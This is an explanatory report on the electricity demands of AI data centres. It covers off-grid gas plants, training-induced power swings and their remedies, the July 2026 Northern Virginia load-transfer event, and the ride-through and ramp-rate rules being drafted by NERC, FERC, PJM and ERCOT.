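The main argument for leaving the grid is speed. A power plant for an off-grid site costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing, according to Holbrook and colleagues. That is roughly how much value a gigawatt of computing hardware loses in a year of sitting idle. They calculate that an AI developer could recover the plant's cost from 20 days of revenue, assuming $100 billion a year per gigawatt. Thomas puts a data centre's revenue at $10–12 billion a year, which would make it about half a year. On either estimate, the plant is worth buying if it avoids a wait of several years for grid power.

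Amazon adds that its plant "won't raise electricity costs for Texas families". An off-grid campus avoids using public lines or taking power from a region that is short of it, but it still competes with utilities for turbines and transformers, and with everyone else for gas. At the rate of fuel use above, GW Ranch and the Microsoft campus would need about 1.4 billion cubic feet a day. That is less than 6% of the Permian's output, so they would probably not move gas prices much, though a nationwide fleet of such campuses might.

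In *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (2026), David Pomerantz, who runs the utility watchdog Energy and Policy Institute, objects first to the pollution from off-grid gas campuses. He points out that they get all their power from gas, which supplies about 40% of US electricity. Comparing them with the grid average overstates the difference in pollution, because gas plants often supply the extra power when a new customer connects to the grid. But off-grid campuses burn more gas for the same electricity because efficient turbines are in short supply, and they cannot import wind or solar power when it is plentiful.

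Day and Chediak calculate that 99 proposed US plants, totalling 126 GW, would raise the power industry's carbon emissions by about 20% if developers built all of them and ran them at 60% of capacity. Enverus expects less than 30 GW of on-site gas capacity across all industries by 2030, which would add about 5% at the same emissions per gigawatt.

*The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary, 2026), from the think tank RMI, argues that the grid is also cheaper, describing it as "cleaner, more affordable, and fast enough". Sharing spare power stations should lower the cost of reliable supply, as the redundancy calculation suggests. "Fast enough" is harder to accept while PJM's studies alone take two years, but a developer could use non-firm service to connect earlier and run a smaller plant of its own when the grid is short of power.

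The main loss to other customers may be the money a large data centre could contribute to the grid. Much of the cost of lines and substations is fixed, so a new customer that pays more than it adds in costs can lower everyone else's bills. Pomerantz admits that utilities do not reliably arrange this. Alabama Power says its data centre contracts protect other customers, but it blacked out every important term and number in the versions it filed. Pomerantz wants governments to offer data centres faster connections in exchange for terms that benefit all customers, and expects utilities to resist.

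Amazon and Microsoft could answer that they will join the grid later. Kilby's developers have already secured the equipment to connect and say the plant could eventually export surplus power. The value to Texas would depend on when they connect, which neither company has said, and on whether ERCOT could call on the spare turbines during a shortage.

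## Power swings from synchronised training

A site can have enough generators and still strain them if its load changes faster than they can follow. During training, the power use of thousands of chips can rise and fall together every second or so. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, is the most detailed public account of the problem.

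### Why the chips work and wait together

In each training step, each chip separately runs its data through the model to get predictions, then works backwards to find how each parameter should change. This arithmetic takes the chips close to their maximum power. They must then exchange results before any of them can continue, and while they wait, their power can fall almost to idle.

Developers overlap some of the exchange with the calculation, but most large jobs still pause at the end of each step. Power also dips when a job saves a checkpoint or recovers from a failure.

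According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), an H100 chip drops from 700 watts to about 100. The power supplies lose a tenth of what they draw, so the load on the grid swings by 667 watts per chip, or 67 MW for a cluster of 100,000 chips. That is about 40% of the 168 MW estimated earlier for a whole site of that size.

If the same chips were working on unrelated jobs, their power swings would mostly cancel out. For example, if each chip spent half its time at high power, at random moments, the total would typically differ from its average by only about 0.1 MW, compared with 33 MW when the chips are synchronised.

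Choukse and colleagues recorded GPU power during a large training job on H100 machines. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or cycles of five seconds to a third of a second. They published the power as a fraction of its maximum, so the size of the swings in megawatts can't be determined from the recording.

### How resonance makes a swing grow

Turbine shafts have natural frequencies at which they keep vibrating after a disturbance, and so do groups of generators linked by long lines. A push repeated at a natural frequency adds energy in every cycle. The movement grows until damping, such as friction, removes energy as fast as the push adds it. For a simple system, the movement compared with what a steady push of the same strength would cause is:

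**amplification = 1 ÷ √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)**

Here *r* is the frequency of the push divided by the natural frequency, and *ζ* (zeta) measures the damping. When *ζ* is 0.05, the amplification factor is 1.3 at half the natural frequency, 10 at the natural frequency, and one third at twice the natural frequency.

Choukse and colleagues list three frequency ranges to avoid for power swings. Below 1 Hz, generators in one region can swing against those in another. Between 1 and 2.5 Hz, the generators in a single plant or in neighbouring plants can swing against each other. From about 7 Hz to above 100 Hz, the heavy parts of a turbine and generator can twist against each other along their shaft.

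The recorded training job overlaps the two lower ranges. It could also reach the shaft range, because a swing with abrupt edges has components at multiples of its main frequency. For example, a cluster that alternates between 100 MW for one second and 40 MW for the next repeats its cycle every two seconds, so the main frequency is 0.5 Hz, with an amplitude of about 38 MW. If the changes are instantaneous, the swing also has a component of about 2.5 MW at 7.5 Hz.

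Even a small component of a power swing can matter if its frequency matches the natural frequency of a generator's shaft. *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026), a presentation for ERCOT, gives the example of a 100 MW generator whose shaft can withstand a continuous 10% variation in torque. If resonance amplifies the variation tenfold inside the shaft, the generator can tolerate only a 1 MW variation in output.

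This agrees with a rule of thumb in *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report for an association of grid engineers. The rule is that sustained swings above 1–2% of a generator's rated power create a credible risk of early failure. The damage comes from metal fatigue, in which a stress far too small to break a part at once can crack it after many repetitions. A power swing that repeats every two seconds occurs 43,200 times a day.

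Zhang and Rose cite a 1970 case at the Mohave power station in Nevada, where resonance damaged a generator shaft. The resonance came from an interaction with equipment on a transmission line, and no one has publicly traced a broken shaft to AI training.

### Why small plants are more exposed

On a large grid, hundreds of generators share each swing. Those nearest the data centre absorb a disproportionate amount, especially where the grid is weak. In simulations by Shamseldein and colleagues, a generator on a weak grid absorbs more of a load's fluctuation than the same generator on a strong grid.

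An off-grid plant has to absorb everything. Suppose three 50 MW turbines supply the example cluster, and their rotors store 4 MJ per MW of capacity, or 600 MJ in total. The cluster's average demand is 70 MW, so the turbines are alternately 30 MW short and 30 MW over. By the formula used for the Texas campuses, the frequency changes at:

**30 MW × 60 Hz ÷ (2 × 600 MJ) = 1.5 Hz a second**

The frequency would swing between roughly 59.25 and 60.75 Hz every second, falling past the point where Ameren starts disconnecting customers. On a grid whose rotors stored 200,000 MJ, the frequency would move by less than 0.005 Hz.

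The turbines' controls could not correct this. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford paper on smoothing the swings, reports that even fast gas turbines change their output by only 10–20 MW a minute. Each turbine would also take a third of the 60 MW swing, or 40% of its capacity, and swings of 1–2% are already a concern. An off-grid training site therefore needs to smooth its power swings from its first day, and the batteries it buys to cover breakdowns can do this.

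### Swings that utilities have traced to data centres

In October 2024, ERCOT noticed that a large electronic load had suddenly dropped by about 300 MW after its power had been oscillating. Instruments first indicated a frequency of 7.5 Hz, but more detailed recordings showed that it was 23 Hz. An instrument that takes 30 readings a second would show a 23 Hz oscillation as one of about 7 Hz. In tests a week later, the load's power swung by 50 MW from peak to trough.

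*Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* (Fan, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026) traces the oscillation to the controls in the load's power supplies. When a power supply draws more current, the grid voltage sags slightly, and the power supply responds by drawing still more. Delays in the controls can turn this response into an oscillation. In the paper's model, the feedback strengthens with the square of the current, which helps explain why the oscillation appeared only above about 320 MW. A firmware update stopped it.

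In Virginia, Dominion saw a different oscillation, at 14.7 Hz, which moved the voltage at one substation by 4%. Fan and colleagues report that it began when four nearby hydroelectric units reduced their output, and that measurements suggested data centre UPS systems were the source. The Texas and Virginia oscillations both came from power electronics, so neither is evidence that power swings from training cause damage.

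*Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a better example of power swings that originate in the load. In July 2025, a line outage in Dominion's territory left one line supplying several substations. The power on that line began to swing by 10–15 MW at 0.4 Hz, and overload alarms went off. Recordings showed that a 100 MW data centre had been cycling in the same way before the outage, although the swings had looked like grid instability caused by it.

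Over the previous year, the data centre's power draw had also cycled at 0.7 Hz and, most often, at 0.2 Hz. Mishra and colleagues do not say whether its computers were training AI, though the frequencies fit that explanation. The swing was much smaller relative to the site's size than the H100 estimate suggests, perhaps because other equipment was drawing steady power.

The nearest power station, a 700 MW plant, showed no relevant effect because the swing had spread across several lines and transformers. This is reassuring for a 100 MW site on a well-connected grid. The same proportional swing at a gigawatt site would be 100–150 MW, and a software change by the developer could shift the swing's frequency into resonance.

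### Limits on how fast a load may change

Southern Company's cap of 20 MW a minute is the only numerical limit on ramp rate, or how fast demand can change, in the seven sets of rules that Zahedi and colleagues compared. At that rate, the example cluster would need three minutes for a change it makes every second. Dominion instead prohibits a customer's fluctuations from changing the voltage at the connection point by more than 3%.

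Choukse and colleagues describe a fuller set of limits. A utility can cap how quickly demand rises, how quickly it falls, and how far it moves within a short time. It can also restrict variation at dangerous frequencies. In their example, the range from 0.1 to 20 Hz may contain no more than 20% of the variation's total energy. A site can meet existing standards for flickering lights and distorted waveforms and still have swings that threaten the grid, according to Shamseldein and colleagues.

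ERCOT has developed a method to calculate how much each load may vary without overstressing any nearby generator. The most vulnerable generator sets the limit. If a tenth of a load's swing reached the 100 MW generator in Zhang and Rose's example, the load could vary by only 10 MW. A second data centre at the same location would then have to keep its power almost constant, because the first had used up the allowance.

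This method is hard to apply because a training job's power pattern can change with its software, and generator owners cannot say exactly how much variation their machines will tolerate. Zhang and Rose suggest that the grid may need a uniform limit instead, which they compare to a library's policy of "whisper voices only". This would spare developers a long study for each site, but it could force some to pay for smoothing that their local grid does not need. ERCOT planned to have draft requirements by the end of March 2026.

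National rules are also at an early stage. NERC's *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations* (2025) recommends ramp limits and designs that avoid the grid's natural frequencies, but these recommendations are not binding. *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks* (Behr, 2026) reported that NERC then moved to draft standards for large AI computing sites and hoped to approve them by the end of 2026.

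### Filling the dips

The quickest remedy is to give the chips extra work whenever their power draw falls. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that runs matrix multiplications during the pauses. It could raise a chip's power draw to its maximum and slowed training by less than 5%.

In the example, holding the cluster at 100 MW would add 30 MW to its average demand, an increase of 43%. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the wasted electricity would cost about $22 million a year. A 5% slowdown would cost up to $25 million more, based on the earlier estimate that a gigawatt of hardware loses $5 billion in value a year. The filler also shares part of the chip's software with the training job, so a fault in one can crash the other.

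NVIDIA's GB200 chips have a similar built-in function. The operator sets a minimum power level, limits on how fast power may rise and fall, and the delay before the chip slows down once its work stops. Choukse and colleagues tested this on real chips with an artificial load, then simulated its effect on the recorded training job. With the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power, the job used 10.5% more energy. The increase is much smaller than 43% because the recorded job must have spent more of its time near full power.

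The built-in function cannot meet every limit, because its minimum can be set no higher than 90% of rated power and brief peaks can reach 110%. A 100 MW job could therefore still vary by 20 MW. The function also wears out, though Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with the five years a GPU typically lasts. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts the life of the smoothing features in some newer NVIDIA racks at only one to two years. Both estimates come from interested parties, since NVIDIA sells the chips and Oracle was explaining why it had written its own filler software.

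### Storing energy instead

Storage avoids most of this waste by charging when the chips pause and discharging when they work. To hold the example cluster at its average of 70 MW, the storage has to supply 30 MW during each second of high demand. The energy involved is small:

**30 MW × 1 second = 30 MJ, or about 8 kWh**

Storage also lowers peak demand from 100 MW to 70 MW, which frees 30 MW of the grid connection for more chips. Filler computation keeps demand at its peak all the time.

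Jensen and colleagues built a 10 kW prototype that combines a battery with an electrical filter that handles the fastest changes in power. It is designed to sit beside a rack and work without instructions from the training software. The parts cost $0.35 per watt, which would be $35 million for the 100 MW cluster. That is less than the cost of the electricity wasted over two years in the filler example, though a small prototype is a weak guide to the price of a finished product.

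In a test on an old two-GPU server, the prototype used 19% less energy than filler computation. Each swing used less than 1% of the battery's capacity, so the wear was light. The team's ageing model predicted that the battery would last about 10 to 60 years, depending on the training job.

A large battery at the site's substation can also smooth the power swings that reach the grid. The example would need 15 of the Megapacks that xAI uses, at about 2 MW each. Together they would store about 50 MWh, some 6,000 times what one swing requires. Buying them for smoothing alone would be wasteful, but a site that already needs the batteries for backup gets the smoothing at little extra cost. However, a battery at the substation does not protect the equipment between it and the racks, and its failure would expose the grid to the whole swing.

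### Changing the training schedule

Developers could also use asynchronous training, in which each chip continues without waiting for the others' latest results. This needs no extra equipment or filler, but some chips work from an outdated version of the model, which can make training less accurate or require more steps. Starting the chips a few at a time avoids a sudden rise in power demand at the beginning of a job, but the chips still pause together once the job is running.

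Two separate jobs could cancel each other's power swings if one paused while the other worked. However, they would have to keep alternating exactly, and the length of a training step varies.

| Remedy | Energy | Training speed | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler software | 43% more in the example | Up to 5% slower | None |
| Minimum power built into chips | 10.5% more in a simulation | Some loss possible | Included in newer chips, but wears out |
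| Storage at the rack | Small battery losses | No change | $0.35 per watt for a prototype |
| Site battery | Small battery losses | No change | High, unless the site already needs it |
| Asynchronous training | No filler, but may need more steps | Less waiting, but may need more steps | None |

### Combining the remedies

Storage sized for the regular swings is too small for the end of a job. If the example cluster is drawing a smoothed 70 MW when the job stops, and the chips fall to 10 MW, the site must take three minutes to reduce its grid demand to keep the change within 20 MW a minute. It must absorb 1.5 MWh in that time, about 180 times as much as in one swing. The excess power starts at 60 MW, twice what the storage can handle.

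Burning the same 1.5 MWh in the chips would cost only about $125. Choukse and colleagues therefore propose storage at the rack for the constant swings, and filler or built-in limits for the rare starts and stops. They tested the storage only in simulation. Combining these methods would require the chips and batteries to share information about how much charge is left.

Software remedies can fail or be turned off. Shamseldein and colleagues warn that an attacker could manipulate data centre workloads to create swings. An attacker who controlled the training software could probably disable the filler too, but a filter in the rack's own hardware would still reduce the swings.

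As a backstop, Choukse and colleagues want sites to monitor their power for oscillations at dangerous frequencies and slow the chips when one appears. If that failed, the site would disconnect some of its circuits. Disconnecting them would stop the oscillation, but it could remove tens of megawatts of demand from the grid at once.

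## The Virginia disconnection of 22 July 2026

On the morning of 22 July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia took almost 4 GW of demand off the grid in about a minute and a half. The cause was a faulty transmission line, not a shortage of power. The fault made the voltage dip several times, and equipment inside the data centres responded by switching them to backup power. It was the largest transfer of this kind that PJM had experienced.

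### What happened after 7:56 a.m.

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the preliminary findings of PJM and Dominion, the local utility. The event began when a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line just outside Dominion's Round Table substation pulled out of the metal sleeve that anchored it. Dominion thinks badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. The failure caused a 28,800-amp short circuit between two of the line's three phases.

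Circuit breakers disconnected the line within 50 milliseconds, as they should. They then reconnected it automatically, because many faults on overhead lines come from lightning or a falling branch and are gone a moment later. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage for customers nearby. Dominion's log implies six dips in 81 seconds.

| Time | Event |
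|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line trips, reconnects at once and trips again |
| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | Each end of the line tries to reconnect and fails |
| 7:56:33 | First loss of load, 2,970 MW |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | Each end tries once more, fails and stays off |
| 7:57:40 | Second loss of load, 1,099 MW |
| 7:57:40 to 7:59:55 | Three capacitor banks switch off and two reactors switch on, which lowers the voltage |

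The loss was 22% of demand in Dominion's zone and nearly 4% of demand across PJM. Grid frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. PJM's control room told power stations to produce less, and the imbalance between supply and demand was back within its limit in nine minutes. NERC's standard allows 30 minutes. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

If they all ran on diesel for that long and polluted at the federal limit for Tier 2 engines, they emitted about 12 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons.

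### Why the totals differ

The two losses in Dominion's log add up to 4,069 MW, which is more than either company's total drop in demand. Dominion's demand fell from 17,448 to 13,579 MW, a drop of 3,869 MW. PJM's fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a drop of 3,779 MW. Neither company reconciles the figures.

The 200 MW gap in Dominion's numbers could be load that came back by itself between the two losses, since some UPS systems return to the grid within moments. PJM's figure is harder to explain. Its demand reached 96,205 MW at 7:56:45, almost a minute before the second loss in Dominion's log. By then, a first loss of 2,970 MW should have accounted for nearly all of the drop. The companies' meter readings or clocks probably don't match, in which case the two losses may have been closer together than they appear in the log.

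Other accounts use round numbers. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) gives a figure close to the first loss alone, while PJM has given figures of 3,800 MW, nearly 3,900 MW and nearly 4,000 MW.

### From a dip to a disconnection

The power supply in an ordinary server stores enough energy to keep the server running for about 20 milliseconds. Many data centres follow a voltage guideline called the ITIC curve, under which computers should survive a complete loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds, or a fall to 70% of normal for half a second. A short circuit on a nearby transmission line can easily exceed these limits. In a similar event in July 2024, the voltage fell to 25–40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds at a time, according to NERC's *Incident Review*.

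The UPS therefore has to take over during the dip. What it does next depends on its design. NERC describes two main kinds:

- A battery UPS carries the computers until the grid voltage recovers, usually within milliseconds, and then transfers them back. To the grid, the load disappears only briefly.
- A rotary UPS uses a flywheel to keep a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. It does not quickly return to the grid, and staff typically have to transfer the load back by hand.

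Many sites also have controls that count the dips. Typically, if three occur within a minute, the site switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it. This makes sense for the site, because repeated dips often mean the supply is about to fail, and each one drains the batteries a little and may stop the cooling equipment.

NERC found that these counters caused most of the load loss in 2024. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, and about 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first. A battery UPS would otherwise have returned its load to the grid almost at once, but the counter locked it out, so the load stayed off the grid for hours.

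The 2026 event has a very similar timeline. The third dip again came about 16 seconds after the first, and Dominion logged the first loss of load 8 seconds later. Counting controls are therefore a likely cause, but PJM has said only that the sites' ride-through performance probably caused the transfer. Confirming the cause would require settings and recordings from individual data centres.

### Why losing demand raises frequency and voltage

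When demand suddenly drops, the surplus power speeds up the grid's rotors, which raises the frequency. PJM belongs to an interconnection that covers most of eastern North America, so on 22 July the surplus spread well beyond Virginia. PJM's net exports to its neighbours rose from 2,119 to 5,304 MW in 30 seconds.

The size of this interconnection is why the frequency rose by less than 0.1 Hz. If the rise is proportional to the loss, it would take a loss of about 50,000 MW to push the frequency to 61.2 Hz, the top of the range in which PJM wants data centres to run normally. A smaller grid has much less protection. With the 200,000 MJ of rotor energy assumed earlier for Texas, the same loss would raise the frequency by:

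**3,869 MW × 60 Hz ÷ (2 × 200,000 MJ) ≈ 0.58 Hz a second**

At that rate it would pass 61.2 Hz in about two seconds unless batteries and power stations responded.

Voltage is the more immediate danger in Virginia. Heavy flows of power through lines and transformers lower the voltage at the far end, so utilities connect capacitors there to raise it. Suppose the flow lowers the voltage at a substation by 5% and the capacitors bring it back to normal. If the demand then disappears, the drop does too, but the capacitors still add 5%. The voltage stays at 105% of normal until someone or an automatic relay switches the capacitors off.

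Dominion's relays and operators did this within minutes. Nearby generators helped by absorbing reactive power, the part of the current that supports voltage without doing useful work. A generator can absorb only so much before it becomes unstable or its protection disconnects it.

### How one group's exit can trigger another's

High voltage can also make a UPS disconnect from the grid. In a simple example, the voltage starts at 103% of normal and rises by 3 percentage points for every 1,000 MW of load that disconnects. A voltage dip disconnects the first 1,000 MW, which raises the voltage to 106%. A second group of data centres, also 1,000 MW, is set to switch to backup at 105%, so it disconnects too and the voltage reaches 109%. A third group of the same size, set to switch at 108%, then disconnects as well. If the second and third groups had tolerated 110%, the grid would have lost 1,000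 MW of load instead of 3,000 MW.

PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* attributes the second loss on 22 July, of 1,099 MW, to high voltage caused by the first disconnections.

The second loss came ten seconds after the sixth dip, so some of those sites may instead have disconnected because their counters took longer to reach their limit. The cause matters for prevention, since removing the counters would not stop sites from disconnecting at high voltage. It might, however, prevent the first loss, which causes the high voltage.

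### How much of the load was AI

PJM and Dominion have not said how much of the lost load was used for AI. The disconnections occurred in two clusters of data centres, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, whose highest recorded loads are about 4,250 and 2,190 MW. The area was a centre for cloud computing and networking long before the current AI boom, so much of the lost load was probably ordinary computing. Dominion's slides repeat an often-quoted claim, which may or may not be accurate, that these clusters handle 70% of the world's internet traffic.

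The event is better evidence of how data centres protect themselves than of anything specific to AI, but AI sites concentrate the risk. According to *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), the 2024 loss was spread over about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations, with between 2 and 85 MW at each. A single site as large as Colossus 2 could remove as much demand.

AI developers may also have less need for such sensitive settings, since a training run can resume from a checkpoint. The operator of a site with few backup generators has good reason to stay connected, because if a counter kept the site disconnected from the grid, most of its computers would have to shut down once the batteries ran out.

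### The third event in two years

PJM counts two earlier events of this kind in Dominion's territory. The first began when a surge protector failed on Dominion's Ox-Possum line near Fairfax, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management. The second received little public attention until the Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) covered it a year later. The table gives the Journal's counts of the data centres involved, as quoted by the blog MishTalk.

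| | 10 July 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Failed surge protector on a 230 kV line | Fault on a high-voltage line | Loose conductor on a 230 kV line |
| Load lost | About 1,500 MW | About 1,500 MW, according to PJM | 3,779 MW (PJM) or 3,869 MW (Dominion) |
| Data centres | About 70 | About 40 | Not given |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | Not given | 60.092 Hz |
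| Return to the grid | After hours, for most of the load | Not given | Within 30 minutes |

Some accounts put the February 2025 loss at 1,800 MW instead. On either figure, the latest loss was more than twice as large.

The faster return in 2026 saved the data centres fuel, but a fast return can create a problem for the grid. PJM had just told power stations to reduce their output when almost 3,900 MW came back at an average of at least 130 MW a minute. NERC had warned after the 2024 event that an uncontrolled return could itself cause problems, though there is no sign that the return in July did.

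The potential loss is also growing. Oladimeji (2026) reports that Dominion had over 48 GW of contracted data centre load at the end of 2025 and has added more than 5 GW since. Most of that load is not yet running.

### One site's uptime against the grid's stability

For a single data centre, switching to backup power costs little compared with losing power. Running a 50 MW site on diesel for half an hour uses roughly $7,000 of fuel, assuming 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour and a price of $1 a litre. If all 50 MW were used for AI computing, an hour without power would cost the site about $29,000 in hardware value, not counting lost revenue, restarts or damage from overheating.

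If one such site disconnected, the grid's frequency would rise by only about 0.001 Hz, scaling from the July event. But about 77 sites of that size add up to the whole July loss, and they disconnect together because they respond to the same dips with similar settings. Each operator makes a reasonable choice for its own customers, but everyone connected to the grid bears the combined risk.

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said after the July event that the data centres were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early. He noted that wind and solar farms once had a similar problem, because the electronics that connect them to the grid also shut down during minor disturbances. PJM and its members responded with voluntary guidelines in 2019. *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) reported that David Souder,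 who runs PJM's system operations, called the data centre transfers "unsustainable".

Utilities could also reduce the number of dips. After the 2024 event, NERC advised them to consider data centres when setting how often and how quickly a line tries to reconnect. Two years later, Dominion's line repeated the 2024 pattern of attempts in almost the same time. If utilities waited more than a minute before the second attempt, and allowed attempts from only one end of the line, a permanent fault would no longer cause three dips within a minute. The drawback is that some lines would stay out of service longer after faults that would have cleared by themselves.

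### NERC's alert of May 2026

Regulators were already working on the problem before the July event. NERC had issued recommendations on large loads in 2025, and the replies showed that utilities and grid operators generally lacked adequate procedures for computational load. On 4 May 2026, it followed up with NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert at its highest level. Its seven "Essential Actions" for utilities and grid operators are to:

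1. collect data on how each site reacts to disturbances, including its UPS settings and whether it trains AI
2. study how much computational load the grid could lose at once without breaking its limits
3. review a site again when it grows, changes its electrical settings or switches to a very different use
4. test new sites before they open, if possible with the voltage 10% above and 10% below normal
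5. make sure that routine faults do not cut off these customers, and help the customers improve their ride-through
6. install recorders that capture how a site behaves during a disturbance
7. set up direct communication and joint operating procedures with the sites

Recipients had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress by 3 August, twelve days after the Virginia event. They did not have to carry out the actions, and NERC cannot penalise them for not doing so. NERC did not address the alert to the data centres, which were not subject to its standards.

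The fifth action also has a gap, because its main target covers load that the grid's equipment disconnects but excludes reductions that customers initiate. All of the 2024 loss was customer-initiated. For these reductions, the alert only recommends that utilities work with customers on ride-through, up to the limits of their equipment.

### FERC's order and the first mandatory standards

On 16 July, six days before the disconnection, FERC ordered NERC to write enforceable rules. FERC (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the first standards and for the criteria for which data centres must register with NERC. NERC had already planned to meet that date, and the order made it compulsory, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026). NERC must also submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.

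These will be NERC's first standards for connecting computational load, as Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, explains. NERC (2026) put five drafts out for comment until 18 September. Three are new and cover:

- connection studies and the data for modelling a site
- operating data and communication with the grid operator
- coordination of protective equipment, and monitoring of disturbances

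The other two revise existing standards for connecting new facilities.

Patel (2026) reports in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* that the drafts passed their final ballot in October. According to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, the drafts apply to computational loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or above. In May, NERC had been considering lower thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kV.

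The higher thresholds could leave out many of the loads that caused the 2024 event, in which the average loss at each connection point was about 25 MW. Some sites have several connection points and may exceed 50 MW in total, but smaller data centres served through the utility's lower-voltage network would not qualify, and dozens of them could still disconnect at the same time.

More importantly, the first standards set no minimum requirement for voltage or frequency ride-through. They should give utilities better information about what a data centre will do during a fault, but they don't require it to stay connected. NERC expects to add ride-through requirements in 2027. A working group published a draft technical paper on them on 30 July, eight days after the Virginia event.

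NERC submitted its proposal to FERC for approval in November, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

### PJM's ride-through proposal

In its order of 18 June, part of the wider reform of grid connections, FERC criticised PJM for having no ride-through or ramp-rate requirements for large loads. Rather than wait for NERC's second set of standards, PJM asked FERC on 16 November to approve voltage and frequency ride-through rules for computational loads of at least 50 MW, starting on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before they could operate. Existing sites would have a year from the start date or from when they open, whichever is later, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026).

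PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), published in September, sets out how long a site would have to stay connected.

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90–110% | No limit |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
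| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

The voltage dips in 2024 lasted at most 66 milliseconds. At the lowest voltages, the draft rules require data centres to stay connected for about four times that long, so a data centre that met the rules would have stayed connected through each dip.

While staying connected, the site may reduce its demand in proportion to the voltage when the voltage is between 50% and 90% of normal. Below 50%, it may reduce demand as much as it needs to, so a battery UPS could still carry the computers. Once the voltage recovers, demand must return to at least 90% of its earlier level within two seconds. During the dip, the site may not draw more than 150% of its normal maximum current, because a surge from many sites drawing more current to maintain their power would pull the voltage down further.

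The draft requires a site to operate normally while grid frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz. Outside that range but still between 57 and 61.8 Hz, the site must stay connected for up to 299 seconds in any ten minutes.

The draft also forbids sites to switch to backup power solely because they have counted a set number of dips. If equipment limits make a counter necessary, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. The 2024 and 2026 faults each caused six dips in just over 80 seconds, so sites that only just met this requirement would have stayed connected, but one more attempt to reconnect the line could have made them switch to backup power.

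The allowance for cooling is a bigger weakness. The rule lets cooling equipment disconnect when the voltage falls below 35%, and the site does not have to count that equipment when it restores its demand. Cooling and other overheads make up 17% of a site's power at a PUE of 1.2, and 31% at the Uptime Institute's average of 1.44. If all the overhead were cooling and every site saw such a deep dip, a repeat of the July event could still remove between 650 and 1,200 MW without breaking the rule. That would be much less than the 3,869 MW lost in July, but not far below the loss that alarmed NERC in 2024.

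PJM says its rules would have mitigated the July event if data centres had followed them. The rules would bind the utilities and other companies that buy transmission service for the data centres, and those companies would have to ensure that the sites complied. The September draft sets no specific penalty for a site that disconnects anyway, but it lets PJM demand compliance within 90 days from an existing site that contributes to voltage collapse or a similar risk.

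The proposal also doesn't set ramp rates, which PJM plans to develop in early 2027. For now, PJM would have no general limit on how quickly thousands of megawatts could return after a disturbance. Limits on the faster power swings caused by AI training would also have to come from other rules.

### Texas and the local utilities

Texas already has an approved ride-through rule, which *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) compares with PJM's plan. Like PJM's plan, the Texas rule requires data centres to restore 90% of their demand within two seconds after a deep voltage dip, and allows cooling equipment to disconnect when the voltage falls below 35%.

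The main difference is how the rules treat existing sites. Texas exempts data centres that, by 14 November 2025, were operating, had permission to start, or had signed certain connection agreements. The requirement for dips to between 50% and 80% of normal voltage does not apply in full until 2028. Slides published by NERC (2026) show that in February 2026 ERCOT counted 5,728 MW of operating large loads that had gone through its connection process. Many of these probably qualify for the exemption. Texas has a smaller grid than the East, so it is less able to withstand losing several gigawatts of them at once.

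Some utilities within PJM set their own rules. American Electric Power requires large customers to ride through at least two voltage disturbances in a row, which would not be enough for a fault like the one in July. Dominion requires them to show that they can ride through at least six attempts to reconnect a line, each lasting 50 to 70 milliseconds. This closely matches what happened on 22 July, yet the data centres still disconnected. They may have joined the grid before the requirement existed, or Dominion may not have tested whether they met it, but the public findings do not establish the reason.

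### What operators say about equipment and cost

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, gave NERC the operators' view after the 2024 event. According to Bauer's slides, it said that cooling is critical after a voltage disturbance, that sites follow the ITIC curve and that they use more than one kind of power system. The same rule can therefore be harder to meet with some designs than with others.

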